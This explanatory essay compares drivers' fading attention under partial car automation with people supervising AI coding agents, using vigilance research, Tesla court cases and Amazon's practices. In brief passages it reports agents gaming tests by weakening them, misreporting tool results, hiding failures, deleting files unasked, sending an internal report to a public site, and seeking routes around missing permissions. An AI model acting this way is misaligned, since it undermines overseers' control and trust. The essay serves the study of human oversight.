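# Lessons from driver distraction under partial automation for human supervision of AI agents

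## What drivers and supervisors of AI agents are asked to do

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. The driver has to watch the road the whole time and correct the car's mistakes. Many drivers find this hard to keep up. Their attention declines as the system proves reliable, and some turn to a secondary task, which is anything other than driving or supervising, such as using a phone or eating.

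An AI agent is a language-model system that turns a goal into a plan and carries it out through software tools over many steps. Agents can take wrong actions, some damaging or irreversible, and a common remedy is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve, check or be able to stop what the automated system does. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, find this remedy in company guidelines and in the EU's AI Act, which makes human oversight a primary safeguard. The job resembles that of a driver supervising a partly automated car, and writers on AI have used evidence from driving to argue about whether anyone can do it reliably. How far that evidence applies depends on what each job involves.

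### The driving levels

The car industry classifies driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5 maintained by the engineering body SAE. Levels 2 to 4 are relevant here. At Level 2, which SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) calls partial driving automation, the car steers, accelerates and brakes, and the driver must "constantly supervise", according to the SAE chart in PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). At Level 3, the system drives, but the person must take over on request. At Level 4, the system drives within set conditions, such as a limited service area, and needs no supervising driver. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, summarizes the person's role in *Levels of Automation* as "you drive, you monitor" at Level 2 and "you ride" at Level 4. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, as TechSpot reported in August 2026,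 while Waymo's driverless taxis operate at Level 4.

A level describes the role that the design assigns to the person, whatever the person actually does. SAE points out that a driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. The safety specialist Phil Koopman draws out two consequences in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*. A Level 2 car need not warn anyone of a problem, because the supervisor is supposed to notice it. And an advanced Level 2 car may drive so well that nobody could tell it from a robotaxi in practice, but it stays at Level 2 because the manufacturer holds the human responsible for safety. The driver of a very capable car must therefore supervise it as constantly as the driver of a poor one.

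### A few minutes of supervised driving

According to the Model S owner's manual, the driver starts Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* by pressing a scroll button on the steering wheel. An icon turns blue, and the car sets off towards the destination. The driver now has both the road and a display to look at. The display shows the roadway and the vehicles, pedestrians and kerbs that the system has detected. Tesla cautions that it may be incomplete, so looking at it cannot replace watching the road.

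A Tesla under partial automation is driving along a residential street when a vehicle backs out of a driveway and stops partway across the lane. The Tesla slows down and steers around it if there is room. A little later, the Tesla changes lanes without asking for confirmation. It will almost certainly stop at the stop sign at the next junction, but Tesla tells drivers never to assume this, because in rare cases the car may not slow or stop properly for a sign or traffic light.

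The driver must also notice many possible errors by the car. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, the car may fail to react to a cyclist or an animal, choose the wrong lane, drive too fast for rain or ice, or swerve suddenly even when conditions look normal. When the system detects that it cannot steer, the car sounds a chime and displays a message telling the driver to take over immediately. But the car may miss a cyclist without giving any alert. The driver can notice such a silent failure only by watching the road.

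Acting is simple by comparison. The driver disengages the system by braking, turning the wheel or pressing the scroll button. Pressing the accelerator leaves the system on, but the car may no longer brake for obstacles. A camera in the cabin monitors the driver's eyes and hands, and the system warns a driver who repeatedly looks away from the road.

For most of such a trip, the driver's job is just to watch. Until the car makes a mistake, the trip goes the same way whether the driver is paying attention or daydreaming.

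### A few minutes of supervising a coding agent

A programmer might type "fix the failing tests" into Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. A test is a short program that checks whether other software behaves as intended. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the agent may then run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant files, read and edit them, and run the tests again.

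An AI agent's language model plans a step and issues a tool call, which is a request to run a command, open a file or use other software. The surrounding program executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to plan the next step. This cycle repeats until the task is complete, and one instruction can set off dozens of actions.

The programmer sees commands, changed lines of code and the agent's commentary. In some settings, the agent also stops at a permission prompt, where a person must approve an action before the agent carries it out. Claude Code's Manual mode shows a prompt before file edits and shell commands (typed instructions that operate a computer directly).

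The problems a programmer must notice are harder to list than the hazards of a street. If an agent weakens a failing test until it passes, every test passes and no error appears, but the fault is still in the software. Mitchell and colleagues collect other cases from the research literature, including agents that delete files without notice, misreport what a tool returned, or write summaries that conceal a failure. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside Anthropic. After an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check stopped it. A person in place of that check would have had to notice that an ordinary-looking upload was now going outside the company.

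The programmer can refuse a prompt, press the Escape key to stop the agent at once, or type a correction, which the agent reads when its current tool calls finish. Anthropic also lets users rewind the agent's changes to files, but this function can't undo changes to a remote database or a live service.

### Approving, watching and reviewing

The programmer could supervise this work by approving each action beforehand, watching as it happens, or reviewing the result. A person may do one of these jobs well and another badly.

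When an agent asks for approval before acting, the person doesn't have to spot the right moment to step in, because the agent stops and waits with no time limit. But the person may not examine the request carefully. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. The 97% figure alone is little evidence of approval fatigue, since most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also accept. The gap between the two figures suggests that people do object when the question concerns the direction of the work, although plans probably also give them more to disagree with.

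Watching requires the person to notice a problem unprompted and act before harm is done. Partial automation relies almost entirely on this form of supervision, because drivers do not approve each lane change in advance and a review after the journey cannot undo a collision. Users of AI agents can also watch, and they appear to do so more as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, Anthropic's study of its own users found that experienced users stop approving each step, let the agent run, and interrupt it more often when something seems unusual. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as small.

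A reviewer checks finished work. In programming, this usually means reading the changed lines before they are merged into the shared code. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and has their work ready for review by morning, according to Anthropic, so nobody needs to be awake while they run. Review can catch mistakes in a draft, but it comes too late for a message the agent has already sent.

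Agent products combine all of these, and the mix is changing. Anthropic complained in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that users who must approve each action cannot "kick off a large task and walk away". Since August 2026, new sessions on several Anthropic subscription plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. OpenAI's coding agent Codex can work freely inside its own folder and ask for approval to edit files elsewhere or reach the network. OpenAI explains that users can send those requests to a second agent instead of a person. Evidence about drivers applies most directly to people who watch an agent at work, and less directly to those who answer prompts or read finished code.

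### How supervisors fail

Automation researchers have named several ways a supervisor can go wrong. These errors often occur together but have different causes, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. A night guard watching a bank of security screens will catch an intruder more reliably in the first ten minutes than in the second hour. Time and monotony are enough to cause this, even if the guard doesn't trust any machine. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), based on Mackworth's experiments from around 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

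Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of an automated system because it has usually worked. Even a well-rested person can be complacent from the first minute. In Koopman's hypothetical example, a driver whose car stops at only half of all stop signs will be ready to brake at every one, but if the car has stopped at 999 in a row, hardly any driver will be ready at the thousandth.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Unlike complacency, which is a failure to look, it can affect supervisors who see that evidence. A motorist may see a "road closed" sign and still follow the satnav past it. *The challenges of partially automated driving* (2016) cites a BBC News report headlined "Man follows sat nav to cliff edge". Similarly, a programmer may accept an agent's statement that a bug is gone while the screen still shows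 the error.

The out-of-the-loop problem arises when someone who has only been watching has to step in. They lack an up-to-date picture of the situation and may have lost the skill to deal with it. Paying full attention at that point does not help much, because the missing knowledge takes time to build. Mitchell and colleagues describe the missing knowledge as a loss of situation awareness, which is the perception and understanding of what is going on around the task. They argue that people lose it when they stop participating actively and only receive information.

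### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, writing about process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits, explains why these failures come with the supervisor's job. Designers tend to regard human operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. They must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

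Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. After months of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may now be inexperienced, and may overcorrect and make the process swing around its target. Knowledge fades too, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. Yet operators usually take over because something is already wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also observed that operators who controlled a process manually would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. An operator who must suddenly intervene in an automated plant has no time to do this.

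She sees similar problems with monitoring. Operators stop checking automatic controls that have worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log, the classic countermeasure, fails because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to save the process. Her deepest objection is that monitoring can be "an impossible task". If a company installs a computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, even an attentive operator can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

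Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She also suspected that the plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Similarly, programmers who supervise agents today may rely on skills they learned before agents existed, which later programmers may lack.

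Bainbridge's paper is an argument based on earlier studies of plant operators and of vigilance, and it contains no measurements of drivers or of people who supervise software. She thought the outcome depended on factors such as how fast the process changes and how much it costs to shut down. She considered manual shutdown workable when the operator can take several minutes to work out what is happening.

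### The comparison as a question

The two jobs may differ in those particulars. A driver has long stretches with nothing to do and a system that nearly always works, but the system may fail without warning and leave perhaps a second or two to respond. The supervisor of an agent also deals with a system that usually works and sometimes fails silently. But the supervisor can often read the code later, and the agent leaves a written record of its steps. Anthropic's glossary describes agentic coding as work during which the user may ["watch, redirect, or step away"](#), whereas a Level 2 driver cannot step away.

 

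An agent's supervisor may also be overloaded. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth separates "vigilance atrophy", which comes from too little stimulation, from the "verification burden" of checking a flood of plausible output that the supervisor did not write. He adds that the same person can face both on the same day, and that they call for almost opposite responses. The evidence from driving is mainly about vigilance atrophy. Its value for AI therefore depends on which features of the driver's task cause inattention, and on whether each part of the agent supervisor's job shares them.

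## How the driving record is used in arguments about AI agents

Writers on AI have drawn four conclusions from experience with partly automated cars. They argue that a person who merely watches a reliable system gives weak protection, that instructions and reminders do not solve this, that designers should avoid the stage of automation where the machine acts and a person watches, and that blaming an inattentive supervisor hides faults in the design. Most of these writers discuss AI in general, including software that only advises a doctor or a judge, and few discuss agents. A security engineer at Amazon has argued against relying on people to approve agents' actions, but a commentator, not the engineer, made the comparison with driving.

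### Watching a system that usually works

The argument that human supervision gives weak protection rests on the premises that people watch a system less closely the better it works, and that a supervisor can catch a silent failure only by watching when it happens. A person nominally in charge of a reliable system will therefore miss many of its rare failures, whatever the rules require.

In November 2024, Financial Times columnist Sarah O'Connor argued that drivers' inattention under partial automation matters beyond cars because coders and doctors were starting to use automated "co-pilots". Her column, which The Irish Times published as *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars*, reported that in studies of several partial automation systems, drivers became more likely to disengage from driving the longer they used the systems. The US National Transportation Safety Board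 had blamed automation complacency for a number of accidents. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told O'Connor that automation affects attention "like giving people a sedative". O'Connor did not discuss agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) are more cautious about AI systems in general. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, they conclude that a human in the loop "cannot prevent all accidents or errors". They use "automation bias" to include complacency. One of their three case studies concerns Tesla. In 2016, in the weeks before the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company's then president, Jon McNeill, tried the system. He wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was "immersed in emails or calls", and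 that he knew this was not a recommended use.

The other two case studies cover airliner cockpits and the missile defences of the US Army and Navy. Kahn and colleagues use them to argue that interface design and an organization's rules also affect how much people over-rely on a machine. They consider the problem tractable. If they are right, the driving record describes what happens with one combination of user, machine and rules, and a company that runs agents may be able to choose a better one.

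In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's autonomy and robotics centre, describes an experiment that complicates the first premise. It measured people's brain activity during four hours of simulated driving. On average, activity dropped after about 20 minutes, even when people were doing the driving themselves. Monotony may therefore reduce attention even without an automated system to trust. Cummings concludes that cars which rely on a driver to step in must be able to detect how much attention the driver is paying. She doesn't extend this conclusion to people who supervise agents. In the same interview, she warns that language models are unpredictable and is appalled by proposals to let them control weapons.

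When the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, a researcher opened an article in The Parliament Magazine with the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The article then discusses doctors, judges and personnel departments, who decide whether to follow an algorithm's recommendations. In an experiment by the researcher's team, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. Because these people were judging advice, the result is evidence of automation bias and provides little evidence about attention during a long drive.

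The same researcher gives examples of oversight that worked. Operators have stepped in when their autonomous car was getting into danger, British child welfare experts have corrected faulty algorithmic advice, and millions of ChatGPT users have spotted factual errors. The researcher therefore calls for randomized controlled trials of human oversight in each high-risk application, and would not allow a system to be used in its current form if it shows biases that its overseers cannot prevent.

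### Amazon's argument about agents

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, made a related argument about agents in June 2026. According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he said that people who repeatedly approve or reject agents' actions start well, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He attributed this to the normalization of deviance, in which people take shortcuts, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcuts become normal practice. His example was an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day, becomes less strict after weeks of false alarms, and eventually misses a real emergency.

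The comparison with driving comes from a pseudonymous blogger, ppb1701, who wrote in *Smaller Batches Sharper Eyes* that the NTSB had been reporting the same problem in partly automated cars for years. Brandwine does not mention driving in The Next Web's account.

The two problems are less alike than the blogger suggests. Brandwine's nurse hears too many alarms, whereas a driver may go for weeks without any event that needs a response. Someone who answers permission prompts all day is like the nurse, and fewer prompts would probably help, but fewer alerts would not help a driver who has stopped watching a car that almost never makes mistakes.

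ppb1701 also describes a programmer reviewing a change to thirty files. A formatting tool has altered most of the lines harmlessly, and perhaps two lines contain the real change. By the twentieth file the reviewer is skimming. The blogger's remedy is to submit formatting changes separately and keep each change small. That would ease what Hallsworth calls the verification burden. The blogger, whose wife worked as a nurse, also thinks Brandwine's hospital story leaves out understaffing.

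Brandwine calls his alternative "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record that it acted on behalf of a named person. Whoever deploys an agent must answer for what it does. If the agent's own script takes down a service, for example, that person is responsible even without having approved the step. Amazon also prohibits certain destructive actions, sets a maximum level of access for each agent, and generates narrower permissions for each task. Brandwine admits that none of this is foolproof.

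Brandwine's account of declining scrutiny is an experienced engineer's judgement, and The Next Web reports no measurements to support it. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for AI-assisted changes after a series of incidents. This need not contradict Brandwine, because reading a finished change is a different job from approving hundreds of small actions.

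O'Connor wrote about AI agents in a March 2026 column, which The Straits Times published as *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*. Her main worry about office agents is that they increase the pace and volume of work that people must direct and review. She cites an eight-month study at a US technology company, in which greater productivity came with mental fatigue and poorer decisions. She mentions driving only as one example of misplaced trust in machines.

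### Instructions and reminders

Drivers get instructions from the manual and reminders from the car. Skeptics of such warnings point out that some drivers know the instructions and are watching the road, but still fail to act. A warning may therefore get a supervisor to look in the right place without correcting how much they trust the machine. Telling someone supervising an AI agent to check its work carefully may fail for the same reason.

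O'Connor's main evidence is a Volvo test-track experiment in which almost 30% of drivers let the car hit an object, even though alerts had kept their eyes on the road. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Nanda Min Htin cites a 2016 study in which participants in a simulated fire followed a guide robot instead of taking a clearly marked safe route, although the robot had malfunctioned earlier.

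Kahn and colleagues put more faith in instruction. They think users' misunderstanding of a system contributes significantly to harm, and recommend that developers communicate its limits clearly and that someone set qualification standards for users. Drivers often learn what their car can do by trying it, or from the notes that come with a software update, and nobody tests them on it. In at least one study, drivers who first used a more capable system also tended to trust other, possibly weaker ones. Someone who switches between AI agents could likewise trust a weaker one too much.

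The disagreement is about what the supervisor lacks. Clearer instructions would help a driver who doesn't know that the car may fail to detect a parked vehicle, but would do less for one who has read the warning and trusts the car anyway.

Practice may work better than warnings. O'Connor notes that airline pilots learn how each automated mode can fail and sometimes fly by hand to maintain their skills. Htin proposes similar training for people who oversee AI, and points to US rail regulations that require training on the limits of train automation. A carmaker would find it hard to make millions of customers practise, but a company that runs agents can at least schedule training for its own staff.

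### Avoiding the halfway stage

Partial automation needs an alert driver but gives that driver little to do. Manual driving, by contrast, keeps people engaged, and a driverless car needs nobody to stay alert. Some writers conclude that designers should limit or skip partial automation, which ppb1701 calls "arguably the worst possible design point".

One way to avoid this problem is to give the person more to do. Volvo's driver-behaviour specialist, Mikael Ljung Aust, and several other safety experts told O'Connor that drivers should keep steering while the automated system gently guides them in the background. O'Connor suggests moving gradually back towards human control until the technology is good enough to jump to full automation. Cummings considers automatic braking and blind-spot warnings essential but objects to convenience features that pass other cars or take exits for the driver.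 Her team recently drove cars in automated mode towards an inflatable dummy at 40 mph a couple of hundred times, and she reports that one system now on the market cannot reliably detect a pedestrian.

The alternative is to wait until the car needs no driver, as Google chose to do when it dropped supervised driving. But according to Cummings, every self-driving car still has remote operators. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped and blocked the streets while they waited for instructions from their operators.

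Both approaches have supporters in software. Jon Udell, whom Willison (2026) quotes, dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" because he thinks it "cedes authority to the machines". He wants programmers to work as they always have and invite agents into their process. Francis deSouza, the chief operating officer of Google Cloud, says that cybersecurity has moved in the opposite direction, from defence led by humans to defence led by AI, with humans overseeing it.

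Programmers using agents can combine full automation with manual work more easily than drivers can. A programmer could let an agent run tests unattended, write a risky database change by hand, and read everything before release. The case against partial automation is therefore strongest for agents that act continuously on live systems, because a person must watch them work and has no finished draft to check.

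### Blame and the moral crumple zone

One argument is that blaming supervisors hides design faults. Suppose a company builds a machine that predictably makes its supervisor inattentive. When the machine fails, the supervisor is the nearest person and has clearly broken a rule. If the investigation ends there, the company has little reason to change the design, and the next supervisor is likely to fail in the same way.

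The academic Madeleine Clare Elish calls the supervisor's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 passage that O'Connor quotes, Elish wrote that the human in a complex automated system may become a component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system malfunctions. This can happen without anyone intending it, and it protects the system and its makers at the operator's expense. Htin sees an example in the Tempe crash, after which Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family and the car's operator faced a charge of negligent homicide.

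Cummings had given a similar warning in 2023, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She had recently been the senior safety adviser at NHTSA, and she drew lessons from cars for AI in general, including language models. She criticized the popular claim that human drivers cause 94% of crashes. NHTSA had described the driver's error as the last event in a chain and cautioned against reading it as the cause. In her view, automation moves human error from the road to the code, where it is harder to find. She also warned standards bodies that carmakers tend to blame users for the technology's bad behaviour. Her article is about machines' mistakes, and she does not base her argument on drivers' fading attention.

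Kahn and colleagues agree that Americans often blame the driver for a crash, but they observe that the software often gets the blame when an autonomous vehicle is involved. They want investigators to examine the system and its misuse together.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury had to divide the blame for one such crash. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. He pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph and overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit for that road. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

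The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) contains facts that help each side. McGee admitted that he had not been looking at the road, and testified that he knew the car was not self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job. If he had been watching the road, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. But the car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the parked SUV, and it did not sound an alert or apply its emergency brakes. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had switched off automatic braking. Tesla wrote in its manual that the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but it let drivers use the feature on country roads like this one.

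McGee's record also shows that reminders can achieve little. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and continued with Autopilot on. On the day of the crash he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings.

The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have confined Autopilot to suitable roads and done more to keep drivers attentive. Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to trial. She reasoned that McGee's admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly as he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the compensation was more than $42 million, and the jury added $200 million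 in punitive damages (Marquette Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled with the plaintiffs.

In its request to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash and that no car in 2019 could have prevented it. The company also warned that such verdicts would discourage safety features that help many drivers but may embolden a few reckless ones. It dismissed the opinions of Cummings and the plaintiffs' other expert witnesses as speculation. One point in the plaintiffs' case was hard to prove, since Cummings had conceded before the trial that she could not know whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Drivers look at phones in ordinary cars too, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without any automation.

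Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Carrier Management, 2026). Tesla also claims that a pretrial agreement limits the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, 2026).

The dispute has since moved to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation, an outside group supporting Tesla, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. The plaintiffs replied in September that jurors had heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict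 and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

The verdict only partly fits Elish's description of a moral crumple zone. The jury placed most of the fault on the driver, McGee, but it also faulted the design. McGee also had more control than the operators the idea seems to fit best, since his foot was on the accelerator.

The outcome may have depended on who the victims were. Most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. In most US states, a driver who sued Tesla and was found 67% at fault would receive nothing. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the jury did not blame Tesla at all.

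### Who answers for an agent's mistakes

Companies that use AI agents face the same question about blame. Amazon said that only one of the incidents that led it to add reviews had directly involved AI tools. It attributed that one to an engineer who had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki", according to Wharton. At least three things had gone wrong: the wiki was out of date, the agent drew a false conclusion from it, and the engineer believed the agent. A commentator at Last Week in AWS accused Amazon of putting more energy into defending AI's reputation than into defending its engineers.

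Brandwine's rule that the deployer is responsible could create another moral crumple zone, depending on who set the agent's permissions. A person who chose the permissions can reasonably be held responsible for that choice, but the rule would be unfair to an employee who had to use the agent with permissions set by someone else. The Next Web reports that IBM has also called for human accountability throughout AI development, and that it warns that relying on humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering".

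Some lawmakers have responded by requiring a human overseer. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. A California bill would require real-time monitoring, and human approval before an AI system acts in critical infrastructure. Htin argues that such laws must ensure that overseers are able to do the job as well as present. If a law demands something people cannot reliably do, overseers will break it in the ordinary course of the job.

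Htin explains the difficulty with the Learned Hand formula, which US courts often use to decide negligence. A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a hospital uses software to find tumours from patterns that no human can see. The burden on a doctor who must verify each finding is practically infinite, so the formula gives no useful standard of care.

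Htin would shift much of the burden to the companies that develop and deploy the system. Deployers would have to give the overseer a workable role, for example by requiring judges to record their reasoning before they see an algorithm's risk score. Developers would have to show that they had followed a recognized technical standard. Both would have to monitor the system in use and report serious failures.

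The overseer of an agent is usually better placed than Htin's doctor, because a person can read and understand a command to delete a database. Checking one such command takes little effort, but the work grows with the number of commands, so a company that makes one employee check thousands a day is itself responsible for much of the burden.

### Reasons to keep a supervisor

Weak supervision may still be better than none, because a human supervisor can be held to account. Brandwine points out that people, unlike agents, fear losing their jobs or going to prison. This fear gives a person a reason to be careful that an automated check lacks, although it can't keep a tired person alert.

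People may also know things that the agent does not. In ppb1701's example, a team made a decision about the software's design at a meeting six months ago and never wrote it down. A reviewer who was at the meeting can take that decision into account, but an agent that reads only the code and documents cannot. Similarly, a senior engineer at Amazon might have known that the internal wiki was out of date.

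Finally, a person must be able to stop the system. Brandwine describes agents that fixate on one destructive approach, such as deleting a database to upgrade it. If a lack of permission blocks such an agent, it looks for another way to do the same thing. A person with the right controls can end the whole run. Without such controls, people have to improvise. Cummings recounts that a firefighter had to knock out a window of a driverless Cruise car to get it away from an emergency scene.

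Only some of these benefits depend on constant attention. A person can be accountable for permissions they set the day before, and their knowledge of a project is useful when they plan the work or review the result. But to stop a harmful action in progress, a person or an automated check has to notice it in time. The evidence on drivers' attention is most relevant when a person has that job.

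## What happens to drivers' attention as automation improves

A common claim is that better partial automation can be more dangerous, because drivers come to trust it and stop watching. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* repeated the claim in 2026, citing experts in a New York Times report. It gives the example of San Francisco 49ers head coach Kyle Shanahan, who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic. He had bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing the system was on.

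One crash can't show that better automation makes drivers worse supervisors. To test this, researchers would have to compare drivers of a more reliable car with similar drivers of a less reliable one. Most field studies instead follow people as they get used to a single system, so they measure the effect of experience, which may differ from the effect of improving the automation.

### A month with Pilot Assist

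Reagan, Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT's AgeLab studied ten volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for a month (*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, 2021). The car's Pilot Assist system keeps it in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. The researchers' equipment recorded when drivers handled a phone, used the car's electronics or took both hands off the wheel.

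At first, drivers showed these signs of disengagement about equally often with and without automation, according to IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show them with Pilot Assist as at the start. With adaptive cruise control, which controls speed but leaves steering to the driver, disengagement was no higher than in manual driving. In *Driver Attentiveness to the Driving Task During ADAS Use*, a review for the UK's Department for Transport, Carsten, Perrier and Jamson (2023) suggest this is because having to steer keeps people's attention on the road.

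*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to 29 drivers in the Boston area. Ten of them, group A, came from the earlier study, and 19 were new. This time the researchers also counted eating, drinking, grooming and other manual tasks. They analysed 138.8 hours of driving on motorways and similar roads, and compared the first two weeks with the last two. The table shows the share of driving time each group spent on secondary tasks that needed their eyes and hands.

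| | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, drivers in groups A and B did secondary tasks less with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, but in the last two weeks they did them more. Drivers in group C spent about a third of their Pilot Assist time on secondary tasks from the beginning.

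IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) says in its summary that drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat a sandwich or do something similar with Pilot Assist on. That summary omits differences between the groups. Group A's drivers handled their phones more in the second half of the trial, and the share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. Group B's drivers almost never let go of the wheel. In the second half, they did not handle their phones with Pilot Assist on, but ate, drank and groomed themselves instead. Group C's drivers spent more than a quarter of their Pilot Assist time using a phone or the car's controls.

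Some of these figures are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers in group B used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about 36 minutes, so their 24.7% represents about nine minutes of secondary tasks. The confidence interval is therefore wide, ranging from a 1.2-fold to a 16-fold increase in the odds that a group B driver was doing a secondary task. Group A's overall increase in secondary tasks was not statistically significant, although its increases in hands-free driving and in tasks such as eating were. Group C supplied far more data, but its difference from manual driving was significant only in the first two weeks.

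Drivers could also choose when to use Pilot Assist, and they used automation less in the second half of the trial. Reagan and colleagues think some people tried the system cautiously and then gave up on it. If so, the later figures come disproportionately from people who liked it, and part of the apparent change in behaviour is a change in who was using the system.

The study appeared in a journal in 2025 (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*), but the driving took place between November 2016 and May 2019, in 2017 model cars. Unlike some newer systems, Pilot Assist could not change lanes by itself or handle junctions. According to the 2024 report, those abilities may create different safety problems.

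### Tesla owners' glances

MIT researchers have also studied people driving their own cars. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021) recorded 16 Tesla owners on free-flowing highways to test whether drivers supervise less because automation has been on for a long time. Much of the change in behaviour came immediately after drivers switched on Autopilot, when glances downwards and towards the centre console rose above 18% and the proportion of hands-free driving increased by 32%.

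Monotony takes time to reduce vigilance, so it can't explain a change in the first moments. More likely, owners had already decided how far to trust Autopilot and acted on that decision whenever they turned it on. Group C's behaviour in the Volvo trial also fits this explanation, although those drivers had only a training session in which to form their opinion.

In *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), the same researchers built a statistical model of where drivers look before and after they switch Autopilot off. It is based on 290 non-emergency occasions when the driver chose to take over. A model like this can provide a baseline for judging whether a driver is unusually inattentive. It can't show how often drivers miss a failure, because the data only include takeovers that drivers chose to make.

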